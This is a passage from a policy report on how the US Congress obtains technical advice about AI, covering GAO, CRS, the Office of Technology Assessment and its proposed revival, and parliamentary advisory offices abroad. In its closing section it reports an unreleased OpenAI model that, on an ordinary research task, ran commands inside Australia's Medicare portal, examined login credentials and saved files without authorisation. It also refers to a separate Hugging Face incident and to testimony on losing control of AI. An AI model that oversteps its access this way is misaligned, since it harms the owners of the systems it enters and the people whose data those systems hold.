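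GAO says it has responded to every congressional request on science and technology, so its help may be limited by how much Congress asks for rather than by how much GAO can provide. A staffer who doesn't realise that a time horizon depends on a scoring rule has no reason to ask GAO about the rule. Congressional offices may therefore need some expertise of their own to make good use of a shared team like GAO's.

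It is also unclear how much STAA knows about loss of control. In her April budget testimony, the acting head of GAO, Orice Williams Brown, listed 44 technology assessments that GAO had finished or started since 2019 (Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*). Eight had AI in the title, on subjects such as medical diagnosis, cybersecurity and the training of generative models. No title mentioned loss of control, although the assessment of generative AI's environmental and human effects may touch on it. GAO has added AI specialists in other teams too. Its previous head told senators that it had tripled the number of staff working on AI, according to MeriTalk, but without the starting number we can't tell how many staff that is.

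STAA's growth may have stopped. Brown reported that GAO would go from 3,556 full-time posts in fiscal 2025 to 3,353 in 2026, and to 3,210 in 2027 even if Congress granted her request for more money. The 2027 figure would be 10.2 per cent below the level at the end of fiscal 2024. If STAA shrank by the same proportion, it would have about 149 people, though GAO could protect it by cutting other teams more. Officials had feared that proposed cuts would end GAO's technology assessments, according to *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress*, an article by the advocacy group CSRL. Congress instead kept GAO's 2026 appropriation at the previous year's level.

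### The Congressional Research Service tests AI

CRS has tried using AI to reduce its backlog of bill summaries. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee that it tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and that less than 3 per cent of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity (FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI*). She asked for $1.6 million a year for more specialised, confidential models and five data scientists and AI developers.

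Lawmakers were "stunned", according to FedScoop. Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, concluded that policymakers "can't have a false sense of security" about the accuracy of AI. Her advice is sensible, but the figure is weaker evidence for it than it sounds. An informed staffer would want to know which models CRS used and when, because a model can become obsolete in two years. The staffer would also want to know how the best of the six models did alone, and how often a CRS analyst's first draft meets the same standards. If the models' mistakes were small, correcting a draft might still be faster than writing a summary from scratch.

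The test does show that CRS was unwilling to publish unreliable summaries to clear a backlog. It plans to test five more tools, including ChatGPT and Claude, in fiscal 2027. Some offices have been less careful. The day before the hearing, Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, had to explain why a summary of one of her amendments contained the words "Claude responded".

### Companies and lobbyists

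AI companies supply much of the expertise Congress lacks. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic $6 million combined, according to Transformer. Only part of this lobbying concerned AI, especially at Meta and Google, and the totals exclude campaign spending. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent nearly four times what CRS wanted for its models and five specialists.

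Moran (2026) writes in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that six of the largest technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or roughly 350 people. The article comes from the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on government. Moran argues that since Congress closed the OTA, lawmakers have had few trustworthy sources on technology besides the industry.

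Congressional staff have good reason to consult AI companies, since even METR depended on OpenAI for access to GPT-5.6 Sol. But a company chooses what to include in a briefing. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, points out that Nvidia has plenty of chip experts but also a commercial interest in the rules on chip sales.

A staffer can correct for some of this by asking a competitor. Anthropic, for instance, has told Congress it wants tighter export controls on the chips Nvidia sells. But this works only when companies disagree. They may all leave out the same facts when Congress considers whether to require outside testing or make developers pay for harm. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, says legislators need a broker who can help them "understand what they're not being told".

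### Fellowships and who pays for them

Fellowships are another source of expertise. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places emerging-technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies. FAI's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship instead trains mid-career staff who already work in Congress or the administration, so it is more likely than the other two to reach staff whom members already trust.

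Some critics say such programmes too often have links to the technology industry, according to Transformer. A fellow might be less critical of a company that helps fund the programme or could be a future employer. A philanthropic donor with no AI product to sell may still have strong views on whether extinction or job losses deserve more attention, and might prefer fellows who share them. Whoever selects the fellows affects which views reach a senator's office, even without giving them instructions.

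Kosar is broadly positive about privately funded fellowships, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government. But he asks why Congress relies on the private sector for "brain power" when it "can just hire it itself". For now, fellows give members help that Congress would otherwise not have, and the alternative in many offices is a company briefing. The conflict of interest would be easier to judge if programmes published their donors and placements, and if fellows stayed out of decisions that directly affect a funder. Congress could remove much of the conflict by paying fellows' salaries itself.

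### Is technical talent scarcest among Republicans?

Hammond says technical talent is short throughout Congress, "but especially on the right". He is well placed to know because staff come to him after a member has told them only to "do something on AI". But he also works for an organisation that trains conservative staff, which gives him a reason to emphasise the shortage. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who co-wrote a draft bill on frontier AI in 2026, has a master's degree in AI, but one member's degree is weak evidence about the staff of more than 200 other Republicans.

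Turnover data give Hammond some indirect support. Republican House offices had nearly 75 per cent more staff turnover than Democratic ones in 2025, and 78 of the 100 members with the highest turnover were Republicans, according to LegiStorm, a company that tracks congressional staff. High turnover makes it harder for an office to build knowledge of any subject.

Hiring by the new Republican administration may explain much of that year's gap, but it can't be the whole explanation. In 2021, when the new administration was Democratic, Democratic offices had the higher turnover, according to Bloomberg Government's *Staff Departures Hit Two-Decade High as Congress Seeks Fixes*. But in *Senate Republicans suffered worse staff retention rates last year*, Hetrick (2024) found turnover 14 per cent higher in Republican senators' offices in fiscal 2023, when Joe Biden was president.

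Crosson and colleagues used payroll data to test whether conservatives' wish to shrink government explained the fall in spending on policy staff, but found that both parties had cut back to a similar degree. The data end in early 2015 and cover all policy work, so a shortage of AI specialists among Republicans could have developed since.

Hammond's claim is therefore plausible but unproven. A survey of each party's staff about their technical training and experience with AI would test it better than turnover figures can. The answer matters more now that Republicans are about to lose both chambers, because a party that loses its majority usually loses committee staff too. A bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate will need some Republicans, and they may be reluctant to rely on technical advice from the other party's staff.

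## Why did Congress close its technology office, and would a new one last?

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which both parties governed, advised congressional committees on technical questions until 1995, when a new Republican majority stopped its funding. On 29 October 2026, five House members introduced a bill to bring it back. Whether a new office would last depends a good deal on why Congress closed the old one, and even OTA's admirers disagree about that.

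### How OTA worked

Federal spending on research rose quickly in the 1960s. NASA's budget grew from $500 million to $1.9 billion in two years, according to CSRL's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*. The committees overseeing this spending relied on the executive branch experts who would spend the money. Two House members, Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat, and Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, spent years building support for an agency that would advise Congress alone, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026). Mosher thought Congress was "outmanned and outgunned". Members who learn about AI models from the companies that sell them are in a similar position today.

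An OTA study usually began when a committee chair asked for one, sometimes on behalf of the ranking member. OTA's staff worked out what the study would cover and cost, then sent a proposal to the Technology Assessment Board. The board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, so neither party could approve a study alone.

If the board agreed, the staff recruited an advisory panel of outside experts and people with a stake in the subject, including some who disagreed with each other. A panel on AI agents today might include an OpenAI engineer, a METR researcher, a hospital's head of security and a civil liberties lawyer. The panel criticised the staff's work but didn't write the report or have to endorse it. The staff then sent a draft to outside reviewers, revised it, and asked the board to release it.

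OTA reports gave options rather than recommendations, which made it harder to accuse the office of taking sides. A similar report on loss of control over AI might compare leaving safety to the companies, requiring them to report incidents, and requiring government tests before release. It would explain the likely costs and weaknesses of each, and a Republican and a Democrat could use it to argue for different policies. The choice of options can still be political, since a report that left out licensing or a pause would help the people who oppose them.

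OTA published some 750 reports over its lifetime. Near the end it had roughly 140 permanent staff, somewhat fewer than GAO's technology team has now, and its final annual budget was about $22 million.

### A bad start and a slow recovery

OTA was not fully trusted at first, even though its board was split evenly between the parties. Erica Goldman describes its early troubles in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). By 1977 OTA's founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and appropriators had cut the budget. A *New York Times* columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, of taking over the agency. Board members also had their own aides working inside OTA, which must have made it hard to tell who was in charge of a study.

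The board then stepped back from hiring staff and choosing advisory panels. John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, made it a priority to keep OTA out of partisan fights. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper that had found little prospect of the near-perfect shield against Soviet missiles that President Reagan hoped to build. OTA refused. The Associated Press called OTA a "nonpartisan player" in a 1988 headline.

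Goldman estimates that OTA took most of a decade to earn this trust. At the same pace, an office that opened in 2027 would not be well trusted until the mid-2030s, probably too late for the first federal laws on frontier AI. It could earn trust faster by keeping the board out of hiring from the first day.

OTA's independence also hurt it politically. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) quotes Granger Morgan, an engineering professor who has long studied technology assessment and thinks that OTA "got into trouble in part" because of very prominent work on subjects like Reagan's missile shield. The refusal in 1984 may have strengthened OTA's reputation but also made it lasting enemies. An office that studied loss of control would face the same danger, because some of its findings would be bad for companies with a lot of influence in Washington.

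### Four explanations for the closure

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to shrink the federal government, and they began with Congress itself. Tudor (2026), in *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, treats OTA's closure as part of these cuts. The same majority also cut committee staff, which fits that account. OTA's $22 million was only about 1 per cent of what Congress spent on itself, but closing a whole agency visibly showed that the new majority was serious about cutting.

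The budget drive does not explain why Congress closed OTA and kept GAO and CRS. GAO did lose about a quarter of its funding over the next two years.

Some conservatives thought OTA was biased towards Democrats, and the missile-defence paper was their best-known example. But this belief was probably not the main cause of the closure, which came 11 years after that dispute and divided House Republicans. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, fought to save the office, and in the summer of 1995 a majority of the House, including some of his Republican colleagues, voted to keep a smaller version of it. The Senate did not agree, and the final spending bill left OTA only enough money to close down.

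Critics also complained that OTA was slow. Its major reports often took 18 months to two years, about as long as a Congress lasts, so a committee chair could request a study to help with a bill and receive it after the bill had lapsed. Such delays would be a bigger problem for studies of AI. If senators had requested a two-year study when former OpenAI staff testified in September 2024, it would have arrived in September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face incident, and much of its material on AI agents would have been out of date.

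Goldman argues that the underlying cause was weak demand from members, too few of whom ever used OTA. The rules made this likely, since most requests came through committee chairs, and Democrats chaired every House committee from OTA's creation until January 1995. An ordinary House Republican of the 1980s could read OTA's reports but had no direct way to commission one. When Republicans took over, few of their House members had ever had OTA work on a problem of their own. Ban and colleagues' study of witnesses also suggests that use was uneven, since it found that two House committees had relied on OTA more than the rest.

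Tudor cites two sources in OTA's favour from before the closure, a 1990 survey of congressional staff and a 1993 study by the American Enterprise Institute and Brookings. The study carries some weight because the two think tanks have different political leanings. But both sources are better evidence of OTA's reputation than of its political support, since staffers can admire an office that their own bosses have never used. Both also predate the 1994 election, which brought into the House 73 new Republicans who had promised to cut spending and had no experience of OTA.

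The budget drive and weak demand together therefore seem to explain OTA's closure best. The budget drive had Congress looking for something to close, and weak demand left OTA with fewer defenders than CRS, which any member could call. Complaints about bias and delay probably made the choice easier. Goldman's claim would be stronger with a count of how many members from each party used OTA, and how often. She also works for an organisation that keeps OTA's archive and is campaigning for a new office, although that would seem to give her a reason to play down the old office's unpopularity.

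### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Goldman judges OTA by a test from David Cash, William Clark and colleagues at Harvard, who found that scientific advice needs three qualities to influence decisions.

- **Salience** means that the advice is relevant to a decision somebody has to make, and arrives in time for it.
- **Credibility** means that the evidence and reasoning are technically sound.
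- **Legitimacy** means that the people affected regard the process as fair and open to their views.

In a 2003 paper, Cash and colleagues found that most attempts to improve one of these weakened the others. If a senator asked about the Hugging Face incident, an office could answer within days by summarising METR's report, but it would have no time to test METR's conclusions. It could make the answer more credible by getting the logs from OpenAI and having several specialists read them, which might take months. Adding a panel of companies, critics and victims would make the process fairer but even slower.

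In Goldman's view, OTA earned credibility and legitimacy but never salience. "Never" seems too strong, because committees requested most of the studies and presumably wanted them. It would be more accurate to say that OTA's work was salient to some committees but not to most members. Cash and colleagues wrote mainly about environmental and development policy, so their test is a useful checklist for advising legislators but not a proven formula.

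### What the 2026 bill would change

The new bill, H.R. 10946, would revive OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Its lead sponsor is Mark Takano, a California Democrat, joined by Democrats Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster and Republican Jay Obernolte. In the Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), Casten says he is confident judging energy technologies but can't claim the same expertise on cybersecurity or genetic engineering. Casten worked in clean energy before entering Congress, Foster is a physicist and Obernolte studied AI. Some of the bill's strongest supporters are therefore among the members who need the office least, and the bill would also have to win over colleagues who don't yet know what to ask the office.

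The table sets the bill's main provisions, as MeriTalk describes them, against OTA's history.

| Provision | Past problem it addresses | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Any member or committee can ask for technical help without the board's approval | Most members had no direct way to use OTA | Requests could swamp a small staff |
| The office must answer those requests within 14 calendar days | Major reports took too long | Answers could be shallow, and long studies could suffer |
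| A bipartisan board sets priorities and approves major assessments | Fear that one party would control the research | Board members could interfere, as they did in the 1970s |
| The office balances the number of formal assessments requested by each party, as far as practicable | Most requests came through chairs from the majority | Equal numbers need not mean equal effort |
| A public annual report lists requests by party | Members could not easily see whom the office served | Low use by one party could become an argument for closure |
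| Outside experts can join for up to one year | Mainly a present problem, that Congress can't match industry pay | Experts could have conflicts of interest or leave too soon |
| The office looks for important new technologies itself ("horizon scanning") | OTA worked mostly on what committees requested | Congress could ignore the warnings |
| The office coordinates with GAO and CRS | Critics said other agencies could do OTA's work | Coordination takes time |

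The 14-day deadline most clearly addresses the problem of salience. Hawley held his "Rogue AI" hearing three weeks after writing to OpenAI. If his staff had sent the office a question on the day of the letter, the answer would have been due a week before the hearing, early enough to help them prepare questions about METR's findings.

The deadline is also one of the main differences from earlier versions. The U.S. Congress' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2022) called for information "as expeditiously, effectively, and efficiently as possible" but set no time limit. It would have let any member request quick help without the board's review, or a full assessment subject to that review. The board would also have held a yearly meeting where members could argue for particular studies. Takano and his colleagues have evidently thought for years about how to get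 more members to use the office.

The balance between the parties is harder to put into practice. Suppose Democrats submit 30 good requests for assessments in a year and Republicans submit 10. Under strict equality, the office would have to turn down 20 Democratic requests, even if it had the staff for them. A party that disliked the office could then shrink its output by requesting nothing. The words "as far as practicable" should prevent this, but the parties could still argue about what is practicable. Neither the 2022 text nor MeriTalk's account of the new bill explains how to count a request from both parties, which is the kind the office should want most.

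Despite these difficulties, the provision would help whichever party is in the minority, which from January 2027 will be the Republicans. They could expect about half of the formal assessments under the new bill, whereas under OTA's old rules they would have depended largely on Democratic chairs to forward their requests.

Temporary experts could bring Congress recent experience of testing AI models, which it lacks. A researcher on leave from a university could explain how a test's scoring affects its result. But many of the people with the most relevant experience work for AI companies, and the bill would let the office recruit from industry. An engineer who planned to return to OpenAI after a year would have a reason not to upset the company. The bill calls for steps to prevent or reduce such conflicts. The office could let that engineer explain how models work but bar them from any study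 of OpenAI or its competitors. Because of the one-year limit, an expert might also leave before a long assessment ends, so permanent staff would have to run those.

None of these provisions specifies who hires the permanent staff. OTA's early experience suggests that the director should, and that this choice matters at least as much as dividing board seats equally between the parties.

### What would the office cost?

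The bill specifies no funding, but the most recent request was for $6 million, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*. OTA's final budget of $22 million would be about $45 million in today's money, so with $6 million the new office would start with less than a seventh of OTA's resources and a wider range of duties.

If each employee cost roughly $200,000 a year, including benefits and office costs, $6 million would pay for 30 people and leave nothing for outside contractors. Thirty people working 46 weeks a year supply 1,380 working weeks. If each of the 535 voting members asked one question a year, and each answer took one person a week, quick answers would take up nearly two-fifths of that time, before anyone started a long assessment. Three questions per member would take 1,605 weeks, more than the whole staff could work,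 so the office could not meet its deadlines.

Many members would ask the office nothing in its first year. A small office could also begin with a few subjects, such as AI, and grow as demand increased. But promising every member an answer by a deadline is risky for an office this small. If it answered late or badly, members might stop asking, which is the problem the deadline is meant to solve. Congress could reduce the risk by applying the deadline only once the office reached a certain size, or by letting the office send a short answer within 14 days and a fuller one later.

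### Enlarging GAO's technology team instead

Congress already has a technology assessment team, GAO's STAA, with about five times as many staff as $6 million would pay for in the calculation above. The draft bill in the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would make STAA a permanent part of GAO by law. The commission also asks for money to improve the team's horizon scanning. The idea comes from the House's former Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, so it has some support from members who have studied how Congress works.

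The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* argues that a new office would differ from GAO and CRS. It describes GAO as mainly evaluating existing programmes and CRS as giving rapid information on every subject before Congress, while the new office would provide both quick answers and long assessments on technology. That description fits GAO as a whole but not its STAA team, which already provides both and can respond much faster than the 14 days proposed for the new office.

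The better argument for a separate office concerns who governs it. STAA has no board of members of Congress to choose its studies, and no rule balances its work between the parties. A Republican who had helped choose a study of AI agents might find its conclusions harder to dismiss. GAO also investigates the executive branch, which sometimes angers the president's party, so STAA can suffer for disputes unrelated to technology. CSRL's *OTA* notes that in June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49 per cent cut to GAO. Congress did not make that cut, but STAA would have shared in it.

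A separate office has the opposite weakness, because appropriators can close it with a single line of a spending bill, as they did with OTA in 1995. Nobody seriously expects Congress to abolish GAO. Writing either body into law would give it only limited protection. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA, so the office has legally existed for more than 30 years without money or staff, and the new bill can simply amend that law.

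The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) proposes a cheaper alternative, a science and technology adviser for Congress with a small office. The adviser would direct members' questions to the right people at CRS or STAA and do research when neither could help. This could help a staffer who has never thought of calling GAO. But the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate would choose the adviser, and both normally belong to the majority in their chamber. In 2027 both would be Democrats, so Republicans would have no formal say in the appointment. Requiring the minority leaders' agreement would easily fix this.

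If Congress will spend only $6 million, STAA looks like the better place to spend it. The money would pay for about 30 more specialists in a team that already has experienced managers and a record of working with committees. Congress could also give STAA some of the bill's best features, including a bipartisan advisory board, a deadline for short answers and a public count of requests by party. A separate office makes more sense with a budget closer to OTA's, because it could then carry out long assessments without neglecting ordinary members. Congress could adopt both proposals, but they would probably compete for the same money.

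### What happened to earlier bills, and the prospects for this one

Takano has tried this several times. In 2019 he introduced a bill in the House with 50 Democratic cosponsors and one Republican, Elise Stefanik of New York, according to Duffany. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, and Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced it in the Senate. In a 2019 press release from his office, Tillis argued that a reformed OTA would help Congress with subjects "as diverse as data privacy, energy independence, and American innovation". The House included $6 million for OTA in its draft spending bill for 2020, but the Republican-majority Senate removed it.

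Support in the House then shrank. The 2022 version had 31 Democratic cosponsors and no Republicans, according to the American Institute of Physics bill tracker *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*. It died in the House Administration Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB6573*. The 2023 version had 11 Democratic cosponsors in the House and again no Republicans, though Tillis sponsored the Senate bill with Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat.

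The 2022 failure is the most awkward for supporters because Republican opposition can't explain it. Democrats controlled both chambers, and a Democratic committee let the bill die. GAO had set up STAA in 2019, which may have made a new office seem less urgent. Another possible reason is that few voters care how Congress gets technical advice, so members gain little by spending time on it. That lack of interest may also have hurt OTA itself.

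H.R. 10946, introduced with about two months left in the session, has little chance of passing in its present form, but its sponsors could reintroduce it in a more favourable Congress. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Committee chairs also have less reason to resist an advisory office than a new committee on AI, because the office would not take any committee's jurisdiction.

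Senate Democrats will still be four votes short of 60. Obernolte's support is encouraging after two House versions with no Republican support. But Tillis, the most consistent Republican supporter in the Senate, did not run for re-election and leaves in January, so the sponsors will need another Republican backer there.

Congress may not need to pass the bill to reopen the office. Because the 1972 law is still in force, Congress could fund OTA through its annual spending bill for the legislative branch, as the House tried to do in 2019. CSRL (2025) asked House appropriators to do this for the 2026 budget. A spending bill also needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, but Congress has to pass one every year, and a few million dollars is a small item to bargain over. But the office would reopen under its old rules, without the bill's 14-day deadline or balance of requests between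 the parties. The board could adopt similar practices voluntarily. It would have good reason to do so while Republicans are in the minority, because they will decide whether to keep funding the office when they next win a majority, and they are more likely to fund it if it has already worked for them.

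## How do other legislatures get technical advice and question AI companies?

European parliaments, influenced by OTA's example, began setting up technology assessment offices in the 1980s and kept them after Congress closed its own. Germany, the United Kingdom and the European Parliament each have a different way of sharing control of their office between parties. In October 2026 the New York City Council and the Australian Parliament both got testimony from OpenAI, which the Senate had failed to get a few days earlier.

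### Germany's consensus rule

The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) has advised Germany's federal parliament since 1990. Roughly every 18 months, all committees and party groups can propose studies, as TAB's head, Armin Grunwald, explains in *Science Advice to Parliaments* (2026). They usually send 40 to 50 requests, but TAB can handle about 12 projects. Its staff analyse the requests and draft a programme, which the Bundestag's research committee must approve by consensus.

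The Bundestag normally decides by majority. Grunwald explains that the exception to this rule protects the opposition, because the governing parties automatically hold the majority on committees and could otherwise suppress topics they disliked. One member from each party group also sits on the small panel that prepares the committee's decisions, according to TAB's *About us*.

Because the committee decides by consensus, any party could keep an awkward subject off the list. But the committee approves about a dozen projects together, so each party has a reason to accept a rival's topic in return for its own. In Congress, Democrats might want a study of loss of control over AI agents, while Republicans might want one on how testing rules would affect competition with China. Approving both at once might be easier than arguing about each alone. It would also avoid counting each party's requests,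 which H.R. 10946, the bill to revive OTA, would require.

The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, a research university, runs TAB under a five-year contract that other institutions can compete for. The current contract ends in August 2028. Neither the university nor the Bundestag may give TAB's staff instructions about their work. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, an older page from the European network of these offices, lists eight scientists at TAB. The office gets much of its expertise by commissioning outside specialists. When a study ends, the committee's approval confirms that TAB has done the work the committee ordered, so a party can approve a report and still reject its findings.

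TAB can also work quickly. The committee ordered a study of ChatGPT and similar systems on 10 February 2023, according to TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems* (2023). Steffen Albrecht's *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (2023) appeared ten weeks later, on 21 April. It explained how the models work and what they could and could not do, with examples from business, health, public communication and law. Five days later, the committee used it as the basis for a public session with outside experts, which parliamentary television broadcast live, according to TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023). Altman first testified to Congress nearly three weeks after that session.

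Ten weeks compares well with the 18 months to two years OTA often spent on a major report, although the ChatGPT study was a shorter piece of work. According to TAB's review of 2023, the study encouraged the office to offer more short studies. The review also lists 12 mentions of TAB's work in Bundestag papers that year and two full debates on its reports. Both debates were about older studies, one on algorithms in digital media and the other on data mining, so the public session is the clearest documented use of the ChatGPT report.

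The report dealt mainly with how people would use chatbots, especially in education, and much less with models acting on their own. EPTA's *Germany* lists a new TAB project on the potential and risks of AI agents, which is closer to the subjects of the Senate's hearings.

### How the UK borrows its experts

The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) serves both houses of Parliament with 13 permanent staff, according to its head, Oliver Bennett, in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* (2026). GAO's technology team had nearly 13 times as many staff in 2024.

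The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) brings academics into Parliament to help write its briefings. About 30 doctoral students a year spend three months there, paid by outside research bodies. Most research and draft one briefing, supervised by a permanent member of staff, and interview up to 15 people for it. POST publishes roughly 30 major briefings a year. Each takes three to six months to produce, has a limit of 3,600 words, and makes no recommendations.

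Eight more senior researchers, one of them an AI specialist, work in Parliament three days a week and keep their university posts. POST runs this scheme with UK Research and Innovation, a public funding agency. A similar scheme in Congress would avoid some of the doubts about privately funded fellowships there.

Any member can suggest a topic. POST's staff rank the suggestions by how much they would help Parliament's work, how timely they are, whether POST's methods would add anything, and whether the parliamentary libraries are already covering the subject. A board then advises on the choice. Its MPs and peers roughly reflect the balance of parties, according to POST's *About our board*, and three of its five MPs belong to the governing Labour Party. The opposition therefore has no veto like the one in Germany and must rely mainly on the impartiality of parliamentary officials. A board like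 this would be worse for Congress than OTA's, which split its seats equally between the parties instead of giving the majority party most of them.

Three members cited POST's research in a July 2025 debate on generative AI in schools. Bennett counted citations of POST in 54 parliamentary debates, committee reports and library briefings from January to July that year. He thinks the figure understates how much members use POST, since nobody can track what they read before a private meeting. It may overstate POST's influence, though, because a member can cite a briefing to support a view they already held.

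### A panel of politicians in the European Parliament

Politicians have a more direct role in the European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA). Its 27 members are MEPs nominated by eleven of the Parliament's permanent committees for renewable terms of two and a half years, according to STOA's *History and mission*. They can take what they learn back to the committees that amend EU laws, so STOA may reach a wide group of legislators more easily than OTA did.

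In October 2024 the panel chose leaders from three political groups. Filote and Furman (2024) report that it re-elected Christian Ehler, a German from the centre-right EPP, as chair. The vice-chairs were Lina Gálvez, a Spanish member of the centre-left S&D, and Ivars Ijabs, a Latvian from the liberal Renew group. European Science-Media Hub's *European Parliament’s Science and Technology Panel (STOA) elects its leaders* (2024) notes that both vice-chairs won by acclamation. Sharing the posts gives several groups a stake in the panel but, unlike Germany's consensus rule, does not protect groups without a post.

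Elsewhere in Europe, Grunwald writes, members of both chambers lead France's office, while the Dutch office belongs to the national academy of sciences and has looser ties to politics. Politicians' involvement helps an office choose relevant subjects but also gives opponents a reason to doubt its findings. Germany tries to avoid this problem by having politicians choose the questions and its office, TAB, answer them.

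### Advisers who work for governments

The UK also has an AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. Unlike POST, it is part of a government department. Members of Parliament can read the institute's published findings and invite its staff to give evidence, but they do not set its work programme. If they wanted to know whether ministers had reacted too slowly to a dangerous test result, they would be asking people who work for those ministers. Congress would have the same problem if it relied on the federal officials who test models for the president.

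### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October 2026, five days after the "Rogue AI" hearing in the Senate, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath to the New York City Council. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads its team that tests for dangerous capabilities, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026). The other three companies sent policy staff, who may have known less about how their companies test models.

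Meta came without pressure, but Julie Menin, the council's speaker, said the other three companies agreed to appear after the council threatened to subpoena them. On 28 September, she and the council's general counsel issued a subpoena to Elon Musk and SpaceXAI, the AI business of his company SpaceX, according to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026). SpaceX wrote back that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend, as CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reports.

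A subpoena can get a company to testify without making its answers more useful. After the council said it would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, SpaceX agreed to a hearing on 16 October. SpaceXAI testified, but Menin called its testimony "simply unacceptable", according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

Menin had a similar complaint about the first hearing. She concluded that no company there could "quantify the risk of something cataclysmic happening", and called the answers "troubling at best". Nobody has an accepted method for calculating that risk, so the companies' failure to give a number reveals less than it might seem to. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told the same hearing that people would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, but this estimate was his personal judgement.

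Other questions could have produced answers that the council could check. Members could have asked each of the four developers present what test result would stop it from releasing a model, then compared the answers. Menin also asked who would be legally liable if a model caused serious financial harm or a death, and got no direct answer. The lack of an answer seems more damaging to the companies, since their lawyers must have considered the question. The answers would also have been useful to the council, which was considering ten AI bills.

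Congress could threaten a subpoena early, as New York did, although most Senate chairs could not carry out the threat alone. New York's example does not show how a court would have ruled, because SpaceX agreed to appear before any ruling.

### OpenAI's testimony in Australia

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared in Sydney before the Australian Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. He was there to explain how an unreleased OpenAI model had got into a non-public part of a portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, on 18 June.

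OpenAI had asked the model to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. When the model had trouble getting the figures, it ran commands inside the government's system, looked at internal files and login credentials, and saved files there, all without authorisation. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model saw patients' records.

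This incident is worrying in a different way from the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a cybersecurity test. The Medicare model was given an ordinary research question, so safeguards that apply only during hacking tests would have missed the incident.

OpenAI learned of the access in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 12 weeks after the event, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). It did so by emailing a publicly available address. METR's assessment of the Hugging Face incident did not include such a timeline.

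Kwon apologised to the committee and said OpenAI should have given a warning even with partial information. He promised that the company would immediately notify anyone affected by a future breach, and said it was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025. He called the Australian breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". That is only partly reassuring, since it suggests that a model needed little skill to get into a government system.

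OpenAI had already apologized in late September, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). The hearing was therefore more useful for getting Kwon's support for mandatory breach reporting on the record than for the apology. An American committee drafting such a rule could quote his statement to OpenAI.

Kwon testified in public, and reporters covered his answers. OpenAI released his opening statement beforehand, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) carries an image from the Parliament's YouTube channel, so people elsewhere could watch at least part of the session. Altman declined to appear, so OpenAI avoided the extra attention he would have attracted, which The Straits Times called the "full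 public glare".

Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed its transcripts and found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. The committee had to take this largely on trust, because the company did the review itself. Australian officials also have questions to answer, because emails and texts reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays in Canberra.

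### What would work in Congress

In parliamentary systems such as Germany, the UK and Australia, ministers and their departments draft most laws, so an advisory office there mainly helps other members understand and challenge what the government has written. Members of Congress and their staff write many more of their own bills, so they need help earlier, for example with defining which models a law should cover. A POST briefing that takes three to six months would often arrive too late. Congress therefore has a greater need for quick drafting help, which GAO already sometimes provides.

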